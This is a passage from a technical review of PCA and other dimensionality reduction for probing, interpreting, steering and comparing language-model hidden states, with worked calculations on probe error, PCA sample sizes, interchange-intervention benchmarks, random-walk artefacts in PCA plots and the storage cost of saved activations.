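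The result is more striking because these data suit PCA well. The first 40 components held at least 98.5% of the separation between the class averages. But this measure adds up squared distances without dividing by the variance within classes, so, like a difference-of-means score, it gives little weight to low-variance components. The tuned full-width probe presumably found something useful in those components. Explained variance, by contrast, would have kept too many components, since a 90% target keeps 443 for EfficientNet-B0, where the best number was 60.

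A penalty can be tuned on noisy validation labels if the errors are random. If 40% of the labels in a ten-class task are wrong at random, a probe with a true accuracy of *a* scores about 0.044 + 0.556*a* against the noisy labels. A probe that is right 86% of the time would score 52%, and one that is right half the time would score 32%. The probes still rank in the same order, but the differences between their scores shrink, so the validation set has to be larger. This fails when the errors follow a pattern. For example, if annotators consistently mark sarcasm as sincere, a probe that learns to do the same gets a better validation score.

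Even the diagnostic use has limits. On CIFAR-100, full width was best when 20% of the labels were wrong, and truncation gained only 1.7 points at 40% and 4.3 points at 60%. A hundred classes can differ along up to 99 directions, so keeping only 60 components probably removes more of the signal than it would with fewer classes. Truncation brought no clear benefit in a single test on a network fine-tuned on noisy labels. None of the networks was a transformer, and the wrong labels were assigned randomly, which makes them simpler than most real annotation errors.

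### Plentiful unlabelled data and few labels

Wang and Zhang fitted PCA and the probe to the same images. But PCA needs no labels, so a researcher can fit it to activations from far more text than anyone could annotate. Njaradi and colleagues study this situation with a mathematical model in which PCA finds *k* directions in a large unlabelled sample, and a linear regression then learns the task from a separate labelled sample, using only those directions. The data have variance 1 in every direction except one, the "spike", where the variance is larger.

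The error in the learned weights has three parts.

- *Missing signal* is the part of the true weights that the regression can't recover, because PCA dropped it or because there are too few labels to determine it.
- *Leaked signal* arises when a dropped direction is correlated with the kept ones in the labelled data. The regression then credits the kept directions with an effect that belongs to the dropped one.
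- *Variance* comes from noise in the labels, together with any dropped signal that the kept directions can't imitate, which acts as further noise.

Keeping more components reduces the first two parts. The variance rises steeply as *k* approaches the number of labelled examples, then falls. With 500 labelled examples and noise variance 1, label noise adds about 0.15 to the squared error at 64 components, 9 at 450, and 0.14 at all 4,096, if the regression chooses the smallest weights that fit. An unpenalised probe therefore does worst with about as many components as labelled examples, provided that the components are computed from other data. If they are computed from the labelled examples themselves, this peak doesn't occur, because keeping every available component reproduces the full-width fit.

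When the task depends on the spike, the best number of components depends on the amounts of unlabelled and labelled data. With plentiful unlabelled data and few labels, it is best to keep only a handful of components, or even one. When both kinds of data are scarce, it is better to keep every dimension, because PCA can't locate the spike. With many labels, compression is hardly needed, because the regression can learn the weights without PCA. Compression helps over a wider range of sample sizes when the labels are noisier or the spike is stronger, and over a narrower range when the task depends mainly on other directions.

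### How many examples PCA itself needs

The reason for keeping everything when unlabelled data are scarce is that the estimated components are then mostly wrong. Let ℓ be the true variance along the spike, with variance 1 in every other direction, and let γ = d/n. For large *d* and *n*, the squared cosine between the true spike and the first principal component of the sample is

(1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)), if ℓ > 1 + √γ,

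and zero otherwise. The table applies this to a width of 4,096 and a true variance of 5.

| Examples for PCA | Squared cosine |
|---|---|
| 250 | 0 |
| 500 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 4,096 | 0.75 |
| 40,960 | 0.97 |

With 500 examples, the threshold is a variance of about 3.9, so a spike with variance 5 is just detectable, but the first principal component captures only 16% of the squared length of the spike's direction. With 250 examples, the first component is no better than a random direction.

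With 500 examples, the variance along the first component appears to be about 15.2, three times the true value of 5, because PCA picks the direction in which the sample happens to vary most. The same formulas give about 14.9 for the largest variance in a sample of pure noise. With so few examples, a researcher therefore can't tell from the explained variances which components are real.

Dominant directions are much easier to find. A sample of 500 examples gives a squared cosine of 0.92 when the true variance is 100. So a small sample may be enough to estimate the first few components of a hidden state but not the 60th, whose variance is closer to that of its neighbours. Real hidden states don't have equal variance in all the remaining directions, so the formula is only a rough guide to the number of examples needed.

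More unlabelled states can remedy this, but only if they come from similar text. For instance, the components that Yao and colleagues fitted to Twitter posts hardly matched those they fitted to Reddit posts.

### How much of the benefit survives regularisation

Njaradi and colleagues' main results are for regression without a penalty, which few researchers would use at full width. In an appendix, they add a ridge penalty and find that compression is best for fewer combinations of sample sizes as the penalty grows. A large enough penalty eliminates the band of sample sizes between "too few of both" and "plenty of labels" where compression was best without a penalty. They map where compression still does better but don't report by how much.

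The table estimates the size of the effect using a standard formula for the error of ridge regression in high dimensions. The values come from the paper's main examples: 500 dimensions, 300 labelled examples, a spike variance of 5, a noise variance of 1 and a true weight vector with squared length 9. The calculation assumes unlimited unlabelled data, so PCA finds the spike exactly. The table gives the squared error on new examples, which no method can reduce below the noise variance of 1.

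| Share of the squared weight on the spike | One component | Full width, no penalty | Full width, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

When the task depends only on the spike, PCA keeps about nine tenths of its advantage over the full-width fit even after the latter is given the best ridge penalty. Ridge must shrink 499 irrelevant directions without shrinking the spike too much, which is difficult because the spike's variance is only five times theirs. When half of the squared weight lies in other directions, a single component does worse than even an unpenalized full-width fit. PCA's advantage therefore depends mainly on whether the task lies along the leading components, as in the earlier comparison of truncation and ridge.

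Njaradi and colleagues also tested their predictions on Pythia, a family of small open language models. They took the last token's 512-dimensional hidden state from the final layer of the 70-million-parameter model and trained linear probes to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, using from 100 to 67,349 labelled sentences. They fitted PCA to up to 102,400 passages from the model's training text and tried 14 different numbers of components, from 2 to 512.

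The results broadly agree with the theory. With 2,000 labelled sentences, accuracy was best at an intermediate number of components, and that number was lower for checkpoints trained longer. With the full training set, accuracy kept rising as components were added, up to full width. With 100 sentences, the best number was high again and varied between runs, which Njaradi and colleagues attribute to a weak match between the task and the leading components.

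Noisy labels also lowered the best number of components, as predicted. Across nine language tasks, with PCA fitted to the labelled examples, the best number for the 70-million-parameter model averaged 185 with the original labels and 98 after the researchers redrew 80% of them at random. For the 410-million-parameter model, whose hidden states are 1,024 wide, the average fell from 321 to 147. The best number rose on one task, WNLI, but that task has only 634 training examples.

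These optima are far from the one or few components that can be optimal in theory. On the film reviews with original labels, the average optimum was 273 of 512 components, more than half the width. The experiment also can't show that PCA beats a well-regularised probe, because the full-width probe had a fixed, weak penalty, and Njaradi and colleagues chose the number of components using the same 872 sentences on which they report accuracy. Since full width was one of the options, the chosen probe could not score below the full-width probe. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error on 872 sentences is about 1.4 points, so picking the best of 14 settings can produce a small gain by luck.

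### PCA and penalised probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of whether sparse autoencoders improve probes on Gemma-2-9B. They collected 113 two-class datasets, covering subjects from grammar to news headlines. Their five baselines included a logistic probe with a penalty on squared weights and a logistic probe on principal components. For each dataset, they used up to 1,024 training examples and used validation data to choose among ten settings per method.

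At layer 20, where the baselines did best, the penalised full-width probe had the highest test AUROC more often than any other baseline. This is the best evidence here that regularisation is a sound default for language models, because it covers so many tasks. But the PCA probe had at most 100 components and no penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how it would have done with 200 components, or with 100 and a penalty. The number of wins also doesn't show how large the margins were.

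Overfitting probably doesn't explain why the PCA probe lost. For linear regression with 100 components and about 820 training examples (1,024 minus the fifth used for validation), the expected squared error on new examples is 1.14 times the noise variance, or 14% more than the noise alone would cause. The probe more likely lost because the components beyond the hundredth, which it discarded, held some useful signal on many of these datasets.

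With very few examples, the choice of settings becomes unreliable. Kantamneni and colleagues went down to two training examples and found that most methods reached a perfect validation score. With 4 to 12 examples, they held out two at a time, and a pair with one example of each class can only give an AUROC of 0, 0.5 or 1. Neither the number of components nor the strength of a penalty can be tuned well on such scores. It is safer to fix one of them in advance, based on experience with similar tasks, or to use a difference of means, which has nothing to tune.

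### Partial least squares

Partial least squares (PLS), unlike PCA, uses the labels to reduce dimensions. PCA's first direction is the unit vector w that maximises the variance of Xw, where X holds the centred hidden states. PLS instead chooses the w that maximises the covariance of Xw with the centred labels y, which gives w = Xᵀy / ‖Xᵀy‖. This covariance is large when the states vary a lot along w and that variation correlates with the labels. PLS finds further directions by repeating the step on what the earlier ones leave unexplained.

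With two classes, Xᵀy is a multiple of the difference between the class means, so a single PLS direction is the same as the difference-of-means direction unless the software rescales the coordinates first.

*P2LD* (Inoue, 2026) uses PLS to detect hallucinations (fluent answers that the facts don't support) when trained on only 4 to 32 labelled answers. For each layer, the method averages the hidden states over the answer's tokens and takes the change from that layer to the next. It rescales the entries, applies PCA to keep 95% of the variance, and uses PLS to reduce the result to one number. A penalised logistic regression then combines the numbers from all layers, 47 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23 for gpt-oss-20b.

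With four labelled answers, the method reached an average AUROC of 0.86 on Qwen3 and 0.78 on gpt-oss, compared with 0.72 and 0.71 for a small neural network on the hidden states of one layer. With 32 answers, the gap was smaller, with the method scoring 0.89 against the network's 0.85 on Qwen3 and 0.84 against 0.81 on gpt-oss. With 4,000 answers, the gap was 0.02 or less on both models.

PCA can't have contributed much to the four-example result. Four states span at most three components after centring, and a 95% variance target keeps nearly all of their variation. The gain more likely comes from the PLS step and from combining all the layers, which avoids picking one. In a separate test with 100 labelled answers, Inoue found that the best layer in cross-validation varied widely from sample to sample. The experiment favours a simple, label-aware method over a neural network, but it doesn't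 show that reduction beats regularisation, because Inoue didn't test a penalised linear probe or a plain difference of means on the same features.

PLS uses the labels, so it can overfit before the final classifier is trained. For example, if 32 states each consist of 4,096 independent noise entries with variance 1, and half the states are labelled positive at random, the two classes will be about 23 standard deviations apart along the difference-of-means direction in the training sample, but that direction will be useless for classifying new states.

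### Selecting entries or features

Another approach is to keep a few of the original coordinates instead of forming new directions. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with sparse-autoencoder features, keeping the 16 or 128 whose averages differed most between the two classes in the training data. Probes on 128 features almost always did better than probes on 16, but on average they still did worse than the penalised probe on the full hidden state.

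Selecting entries is risky if the test examples are used to choose them. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) probes hidden states with 5,376 entries to predict whether a model's answer will survive further computation. Suppose all the entries of such states were independent noise, and a researcher had 48 examples with random labels, 24 in each class. If the researcher keeps the 107 entries (2%) whose class averages differ most over all 48 examples, those averages will differ by an average of about 0.77 standard deviations by chance alone.

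The researcher then splits the examples in half, trains a simple probe on one half and tests it on the other. Both halves were used to choose the entries, so the test half shows the same differences between the classes. Added up over 107 entries, these differences separate the classes by almost eight standard deviations, and the test AUROC is close to 1. On new examples it would be 0.5. Splitting the data before selecting the entries prevents this inflated score.

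Milder versions of this mistake are common. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that they used test scores to choose which autoencoders and how many features to use in later experiments. This leak favoured the autoencoders, which still performed worse, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion.

Fitting PCA on the test examples does less harm because PCA doesn't use their labels, but it can still make a result misleading when examples are few. If hidden states vary equally in 4,096 directions, the components fitted to 500 training states capture on average about 12% of a new state's squared length. If the fit includes that state, the full set of components captures all of it. The reduction therefore removes less from the test states than it will from states collected later.

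Wang and Zhang avoid this by computing the average and the components from the training images alone. In cross-validation, rescaling, PCA, PLS, the selection of entries and the choice of penalty should all use only the training part of each split. The PCA fit can also include unlabelled states from other prompts, as long as none comes from the test set.

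## Explaining, steering and comparing models in a reduced space

A probe on truncated states supports only the claim that some property is readable from *k* numbers, which held-out labels can test. Researchers often also use those numbers to explain how a model reaches its answers, to change its behaviour, or to compare it with another model. These uses can go wrong even when truncation does not reduce a probe's accuracy.

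### Explanations that fit only familiar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a low-dimensional account of a model still predicts its behaviour on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers of width 32 on strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, the model must find the most recent one still open. The second attention layer does this by comparing a query vector at the current position with key vectors at earlier positions.

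Friedman and colleagues recorded the queries and keys for 1,000 training strings and found their leading directions by singular value decomposition (equivalent to PCA if the data are centred first). They then projected every query and key onto the first few directions and ran the rest of the model as usual. With as few as four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on strings whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions diverged considerably from the original's.

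There was a similar gap on strings nested more deeply than any in training. The original model closed about 75% of brackets correctly, and a version with eight dimensions failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right. At shallower depths, both versions made the same kind of mistake, attending to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Someone who studied only the simplified model would explain these shared errors correctly but underestimate how well the original generalises.

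One cause is that the directions are fitted to a particular sample. Suppose the queries are constant along some direction for depths 1 to 10 and change only from depth 11. That direction has no variance in the training strings, so truncation drops it, and no check on training strings can reveal the loss. But this doesn't explain the failures on new patterns within ten levels. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the directions dropped there carry finer distinctions, which vary little and aren't needed for easy strings. One of the leading directions, by contrast, makes the coarser distinction between odd and even depths. Fitting the directions to a broader sample would help with greater depths but not necessarily with new patterns within ten levels.

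A simplification that needs no sample can mislead too. Friedman and colleagues also made the second layer put all its attention on the highest-scoring position. This version matched the original except on deeply nested strings, where it did slightly better, so an explanation based on it would overestimate the model's ability on those strings.

The gap also appeared in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained them on Java functions and truncated one attention head at a time. The truncated models' predictions matched the originals' less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no difference. The gap was largest for words that had already occurred in the function. When one head kept 16 of its 64 dimensions, agreement on these words fell to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in another language.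 That head appears to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. The gap was smaller for whitespace and Java keywords, which are often predictable from nearby characters.

Friedman and colleagues left larger models to future work, and the evidence since then is mostly indirect. For example, tailcalled found that Llama 3-8B uses different subspaces for different texts. Testing an explanation directly requires changing selected directions in a running model and checking whether its answers change as the explanation predicts.

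### Swapping selected directions between prompts

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses such changes to compare ways of finding where a model stores an intermediate result. Each test has five steps.

1. Run the model on one prompt and record the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run it on a second prompt and record the corresponding state h₂.
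3. Replace h only along selected directions: h′ = h + P(h₂ − h), where the matrix P projects onto those directions.
4. Put h′ in place of h and let the model finish the first prompt.
5. Check whether the answer is the one that the hypothesis about these directions predicts.

Suppose the first prompt asks for the colour of a brown box and lists brown as option D, after A, B and C. In the second prompt, the right answer is second in the list, and the options are labelled with different letters. The model should now answer B if the selected directions carry only the position of the right answer, or give the right answer's letter from the second prompt if they carry the letter itself.

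The linear methods differ only in P. The first swaps the full vector, so P is the identity matrix. The second swaps some of the original entries, and the third swaps some of the principal components. Sparse autoencoder features work similarly, except that the conversion into features isn't linear. For all but the full vector, a training procedure picks the entries, components or features whose swap best produces the predicted answers. PCA therefore only supplies another set of axes here. It doesn't truncate anything, so the training procedure can pick the 900th component as well as the first.

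Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts with random perpendicular directions, rather than a ready-made list, and adjusts them by gradient descent until swapping them has the predicted effect. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers. The colour questions are like the one above, the science questions are at grade-school level, and the city questions test whether a method can change one fact about a city without changing the others.

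| What the directions should carry | Full vector | Original entries | PCA | Autoencoder features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour questions: answer letter | 77 | 86 | 65 | 80 | 94 |
| Colour questions: answer position | 46 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 77 |
| Science questions: answer letter | 68 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 88 |
| Science questions: answer position | 47 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 74 |
| City: continent | 53 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 75 |
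| City: country | 47 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 58 |
| City: language | 47 | 58 | 53 | 55 | 63 |
| Addition: carrying the one | 35 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 54 |

Swapping the full vector does badly on average because it changes everything at once. If the test is to change a city's continent but not its language, a full swap changes both. In the best layer, though, a full swap successfully changed the answer letter in 100% of cases on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Keeping every dimension helps locate a variable only if the researcher then selects among the directions.

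PCA rarely improved on the original entries. Mueller and colleagues report 18 comparisons by accuracy across all models, and PCA scored higher in two, both on science questions. It did worst on the colour questions, trailing by 6 to 27 points. Mueller and colleagues suspect that about 100 training examples were too few to estimate good components. So small a sample also yields few components, and the swap can't change anything outside them.

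PCA also trailed on all six city comparisons, by 3 to 6 points. The city task has 100,000 training examples, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), so scarce data can't be the whole explanation. A more likely reason is that the components capture whatever varies most between prompts, so a single component may mix the continent with several unrelated properties.

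DAS had the best average in every row, and it also reduces the hidden state to a subspace, so the results don't count against small subspaces in themselves. They favour searching the full width and choosing the subspace by its effect on the model's answers. Part of the lead is unsurprising, because DAS can adjust its directions to the measure used for scoring, while the other methods can only choose among fixed ones. On Gemma-2-2B, however, DAS reached only 31% for carrying the one, which Mueller and colleagues consider chance level.

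A team in the shared task described by Arad and colleagues improved on DAS by adding nonlinear steps. On the city questions with Llama, the simpler of its two versions raised the averages from 75, 58 and 63 to 84, 70 and 72. The other version, which had an extra neural network, did no better on those questions, and the simpler version didn't help on addition. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can find a variable that the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself. One could test for this by applying the method to a copy of the model with random weights, where it should fail.

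### Different directions for different regions

PCA, original entries and DAS all use the same set of directions for every hidden state. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with its own centre and ten directions of variation. Some regions cover a single word in different contexts, while others cover a broad theme such as films.

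A region and ten coordinates then describe a state, apart from some noise. But the 8,000 regions together require 88,000 vectors (8,000 centres and 80,000 directions), many times the width of either model. Like the earlier curve of sines and cosines, the states can be low-dimensional in each neighbourhood without fitting into any one small subspace.

Shafran and colleagues tested the regions on eight of the benchmark's tasks, letting the training procedure choose among centres and directions. The regions outscored PCA on seven. On the task involving a city's continent in Gemma, the regions scored 85.7% and PCA scored 70.0%. DAS outscored the regions on six of the eight tasks. Differences of a point or two mean little, because Shafran and colleagues measured their own method on the validation data and copied the other scores from Mueller and colleagues.

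Using only the cluster centres, without the local directions, hardly changed accuracy on facts about cities in Gemma, but it lowered accuracy on the position of the right answer from 80% to 39%. Replacing every state with the centre of its cluster would therefore preserve the information about cities but lose much of the information about the answer's position.

The centres are also useful for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states as it runs. When Shafran and colleagues moved a state partway towards a centre, the text usually took up the theme of that region. On Gemma, the median score for theme and fluency was about twice that of autoencoder features. On Llama, it was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Prompting the model to discuss the theme worked better than either method.

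### Steering needs the part outside the subspace

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, use PCA to steer sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. They wrote 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts in which a user favours an option other than the model's own choice. Every prompt ends with the answer "A", which is the user's choice in one prompt of each pair and the model's in the other. They ran PCA on the differences between the paired hidden states to get the steering subspace, with 100 components for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and 150 for Gemma-2-9B.

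Let μ be the average difference, p the part of h − μ inside the subspace and r the remainder. Steering replaces h with

h̃ = μ + β²p + βr.

Nothing changes when β = 1. Chen and colleagues wanted honesty to rise steadily as β increased from 0.5 to 1.8, so they calculated the rank correlation between β and the share of honest answers and averaged it over three models and three datasets.

| Version | Average rank correlation |
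|---|---|
| Both parts | +0.92 |
| Subspace part only | −0.21 |
| Remainder only | +0.18 |

Neither part works alone. Each correlation is computed from six values of β, so an average over nine unrelated cases would typically differ from zero by about 0.15 by chance. The two lower figures are therefore compatible with no trend, while +0.92 is far outside that range.

Without the remainder, the model sometimes stopped functioning. At β = 1.8, Llama on two datasets and Gemma on another gave almost no honest or sycophantic answers. This is unsurprising, because keeping 100 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions is a severe truncation, and milder truncation had already multiplied GPT-2's perplexity. The experiment shows that the remainder has to be present, but none of the reported versions scales p and leaves r unchanged, so whether steering also has to scale r is untested.

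Such a version would be informative because β has two effects. Apart from the constant μ, the new state is β(βp + r). The inner β makes the subspace part larger relative to the remainder, and the outer β rescales the whole state. Later blocks largely undo this rescaling when they normalise their input, but it also changes how much their own additions count, since they add to a longer or shorter vector.

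It is also unclear what the subspace represents. Centring the differences subtracts their average, which is the difference-of-means direction that many steering methods use. The components therefore describe how the difference between the two prompts varies from question to question. Chen and colleagues rely on the observed effect and do not claim a mechanism. A comparison with 100 random directions would show how much of that effect depends on PCA.

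The method also worked on questions without answer options. Using the same components, Chen and colleagues measured an average correlation of +0.94 on two open-ended tasks, though with only 30 examples for each model and task. The method's basis comes from a narrow sample, but unlike the truncated bracket models, it doesn't discard anything outside that basis, which may be why it still worked when the format changed.

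### Smooth curves from random data

PCA plots can show patterns that aren't in the data. Kitouni and colleagues list several studies, including Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in which data without oscillations had oscillating principal components.

A random walk shows how this happens. Start at a point in a space with very many dimensions and add an independent random vector at each step. The walk never turns back on purpose or repeats itself, but two points close in time share most of their steps and so lie close together. Let time run from 0 to 1. After centring, the covariance between the positions at times s and t is, in each dimension, proportional to

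K(s, t) = ⅓ − max(s, t) + (s² + t²)/2.

The eigenfunctions of K are cos(πkt), for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with eigenvalues 1/(π²k²). Along component k, the walk therefore traces a cosine with k half-waves. The eigenvalues add up to 1/6, so component k explains a share of

6/(π²k²)

of the variance. That is about 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. Because cos 2πt = 2cos²πt − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola.

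This matters for plots across layers because the residual stream is also a running sum. If 32 layers each added an unrelated random vector of similar length, one token's states would form a random walk of 33 points. The first two principal components would explain 76% of the variance, and the plot would show an arc from the first layer to the last. An arc is therefore not evidence that the layers progress towards a result in stages. A fair comparison is a simulated random walk whose steps have the same lengths as the vectors the real layers add.

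*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* presents plots of both kinds for GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B. They show a clear progression from layer to layer, which a running sum would produce anyway, and they show attention outputs and MLP outputs in separate regions. Accumulation can't explain this separation, because the plots use each output before the model adds it to the residual stream.

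For LLaMA, the study used PCA to reduce the states from 4,096 to 512 dimensions before plotting, but measured vector lengths at full width. The reduction alone doesn't change a plot of the first two components, because they are the same whether PCA keeps 512 components or all 4,096. But scaling the states to equal length, or dropping some layers or tokens, between the reduction and the plot can change which directions come first.

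Plots across token positions need similar care. In GPT-2, the averaged states trace a regular curve through all six leading components. Independent evidence supports this curve, because earlier researchers had found a helix in the vectors that GPT-2 learns for each position. LLaMA has no such vectors. In its plots, the early positions form a long tail that runs into a cloud, and the pattern disappears after the first few components. The study does not determine whether this pattern comes from the way LLaMA encodes position or from attention drawing on more and more earlier tokens.

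Kitouni and colleagues write that a telltale sign of artefacts is each component having its own frequency, with the lower frequencies explaining more of the variance. In their network for nuclear physics, the vectors for proton numbers also split into odd and even, which gradual drift wouldn't produce.

They also used the network to test their PCA plots. They laid out a grid of points in the plane of two components, mapped each point back to full width with the other components set to their averages, and coloured it by the network's output. For a small network that does modular addition, this map shows wedges around a circle, one for each answer. In the nuclear network, the vectors lie roughly on a helix, and stretching the helix shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant. There would be no reason for stretching a random walk to have such a simple effect, even though its plot might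 look just as orderly.

### Comparing datasets and layers

Coordinates from two separately fitted PCAs are not directly comparable. The third coordinate in one has no connection with the third in the other, and even the same direction can come out with the opposite sign. Suppose one probe has weights a on the components V₁ of one dataset, and another has weights b on the components V₂ of a second. Their full-width directions are V₁a and V₂b, whose dot product is aᵀV₁ᵀV₂b. This equals aᵀb only if the two sets of components are the same. In Yao and colleagues' data, the components for Twitter posts and Reddit posts were almost unrelated.

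Mapping the directions back to full width makes the comparison valid but doesn't restore what truncation removed. Suppose two datasets share the same useful direction in 4,096 dimensions, and each analysis keeps 64 components unrelated to that direction and to the other analysis's components. The two truncated directions would have an average cosine of about 64/4,096, or 0.016, and a researcher could easily conclude that the datasets have nothing in common. Real components overlap more than random ones, so the error would usually be smaller. The safest comparison uses probes trained at full width. If reduction is necessary, a single PCA fitted to equal numbers of states from both datasets gives both probes the same axes.

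A shared basis is also useful for comparing layers, or a model before and after a change. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* recommends fitting PCA once and applying it to every run, with the same axis limits. However, changes outside the plotted plane won't show, so the plot can look the same even when the model has changed. An easy way to check for this is to measure the length of the difference between the full-width activations.

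### Comparing models of different widths

Models with widths of 2,048 and 4,096 have no common space to map back to. Researchers can still compare how well a probe does on each, but the probe on the wider model has twice as many inputs. Reducing both models' activations to the same number of dimensions, *k*, removes that difference.

An experiment on a related problem shows how much the number of dimensions can matter. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual probe by predicting hidden states from known features, such as the speaker, the speech sounds and the words. They measure what a group of features contributes by removing it and seeing how much more of the variance in the hidden states goes unexplained. The word group has 100 dimensions, and the acoustic group has 25.

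When Shen and colleagues cut the word features to 25 principal components, the features kept 57% of their contribution to the speech model wav2vec2. With 10 components, they kept 29%. Shen and colleagues conclude that much of the measured contribution reflects the number of dimensions. But shortening a word vector also removes information about the word, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having fewer dimensions from the effect of losing that information.

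In a more relevant control, they shuffled a group of features across examples, which keeps the number of inputs the same but destroys the information. The results closely matched those from removing the group, so the number of inputs alone made little difference to a regression with a tuned penalty. To compare two language models in the same way, one could pad the narrower model's states with 2,048 shuffled entries and train both probes at a width of 4,096, without discarding anything from either model.

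Using the same *k* for both models can also bias the comparison, because 64 components may hold most of the variance in one model and little in the other. Massive activations alone could cause such a difference. If the ranking of the two models is the same at several values of *k* and at full width, the number of dimensions probably doesn't explain the ranking. If the ranking changes, the comparison partly reflects how each model distributes its variance.

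Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of wav2vec2 to identify speakers. In its top layers, the speaker accounts for nearly all the variance that the features can explain, and speech sounds add almost nothing. Yet an ordinary probe can read the speech sounds from those layers better than chance. Someone who compared this model with the original on a few leading components might conclude that fine-tuning had erased the speech sounds, even though it had only reduced their share of the variance.

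## What it costs to store and analyse full hidden states

Whether researchers can afford full width depends mostly on how many hidden states they save. The size of a collection in bytes is

prompts × tokens per prompt × layers × *d* × bytes per number.

At 16 bits (two bytes) per number, a state of width 4,096 takes 8,192 bytes and one of width 1,536 takes 3,072. The table gives the totals for 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens each in a model with 32 layers.

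| What the researcher saves | Width 1,536 | Width 4,096 | 64 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, all layers | 492 GB | 1.3 TB | 20 GB |
| Every token, one layer | 15 GB | 41 GB | 640 MB |
| Last token, all layers | 983 MB | 2.6 GB | 41 MB |
| Last token, one layer | 31 MB | 82 MB | 1.3 MB |

Keeping 64 of 4,096 components reduces storage by a factor of 64, while keeping only the last of 500 tokens reduces it by a factor of 500. Across all 32 layers, full-width states for the last token take about an eighth of the space of 64-component states for every token. Storing only one layer reduces the space by another factor of 32.

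Leaving out tokens loses information too, but researchers often know in advance which positions they will read and rarely know which directions carry the property they want to study. Merrill and Srivastava, for example, needed only the last layer's states at the ends of sentences. Saving fewer tokens matters most for models that reason at length, since saving every layer for a single 20,000-token transcript takes 5.2 GB at width 4,096.

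### Storing states or computing them again

The largest documented collections of hidden states come from training sparse autoencoders, which takes billions of states. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 of these networks on Google's Gemma 2 models. Eight billion states from one place in one layer of the 9-billion-parameter model took up about 110 terabytes at 32 bits per number, and the whole project stored over 20 petabytes. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor for Gemma 3, stored about 110 petabytes.

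Storing activations on this scale can still cost less than generating them again. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that keeping them for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them once more. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a similar collection for Llama-3.1-8B, reports a decision not to save them because a token of text takes 2 bytes and its hidden state about 8,000, which would have demanded too much storage and disk speed. Instead, the model generated new states to refill a buffer whenever the autoencoders had used half of it.

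Whether to save the states or regenerate them depends on how often researchers will read them and how many layers they need at once. An 8-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion operations per token, so a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second could regenerate the states of all 5 million tokens in the example in about 13 minutes. Reading the 1.3 TB from a disk at 1 GB per second would take 22 minutes, and reading one layer would take 41 seconds. Saving every layer therefore brings little benefit if each analysis reads them all.

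For cross-layer transcoders (networks trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs), *CLT-Forge* (2026) also finds caching more efficient once training reuses the activations several times. Reuse can also reduce the number of states that must be stored. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) replays a limited set of states instead of storing new ones for every training step. This cut storage at least eightfold in every configuration tested, and up to 64-fold for smaller autoencoders with long training runs.

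### Probes and covariance matrices

Storage grows in proportion to width, but the number of values that some analyses have to estimate or store grows faster. The table gives this number for each analysis.

| Analysis | Formula | 64 components | Width 1,536 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | *d* | 64 | 1,536 | 4,096 |
| Linear probe | *d* + 1 | 65 | 1,537 | 4,097 |
| Covariance matrix | *d*² | 4,096 | 2.4 million | 16.8 million |

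Computing a difference of means over 10,000 states of width 4,096 requires about 41 million additions, which take a fraction of a second. One pass of probe training takes a few times as many operations. Reducing the states first hardly saves any time, because PCA requires more computation than the probe.

For hidden states of width *d* = 4,096, the covariance matrix takes up 67 MB at 32 bits per number. The time needed to find its eigenvectors is proportional to *d*³, so width 4,096 takes about 19 times as long as width 1,536, but an ordinary computer can still do it in seconds to minutes.

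Inverting the covariance matrix C is harder. With fewer examples than dimensions, some directions have zero variance in the sample, and inverting C would mean dividing by zero. Methods that use the inverse, including canonical correlation analysis and Mahalanobis distance (which measures each direction in units of its standard deviation), therefore need regularisation. This usually means adding a small constant α to every eigenvalue, which replaces C with C + αI.

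Having few examples does make some calculations cheaper. With X for the centred states and y for the centred labels, ridge regression has the solution

w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + αI)⁻¹y.

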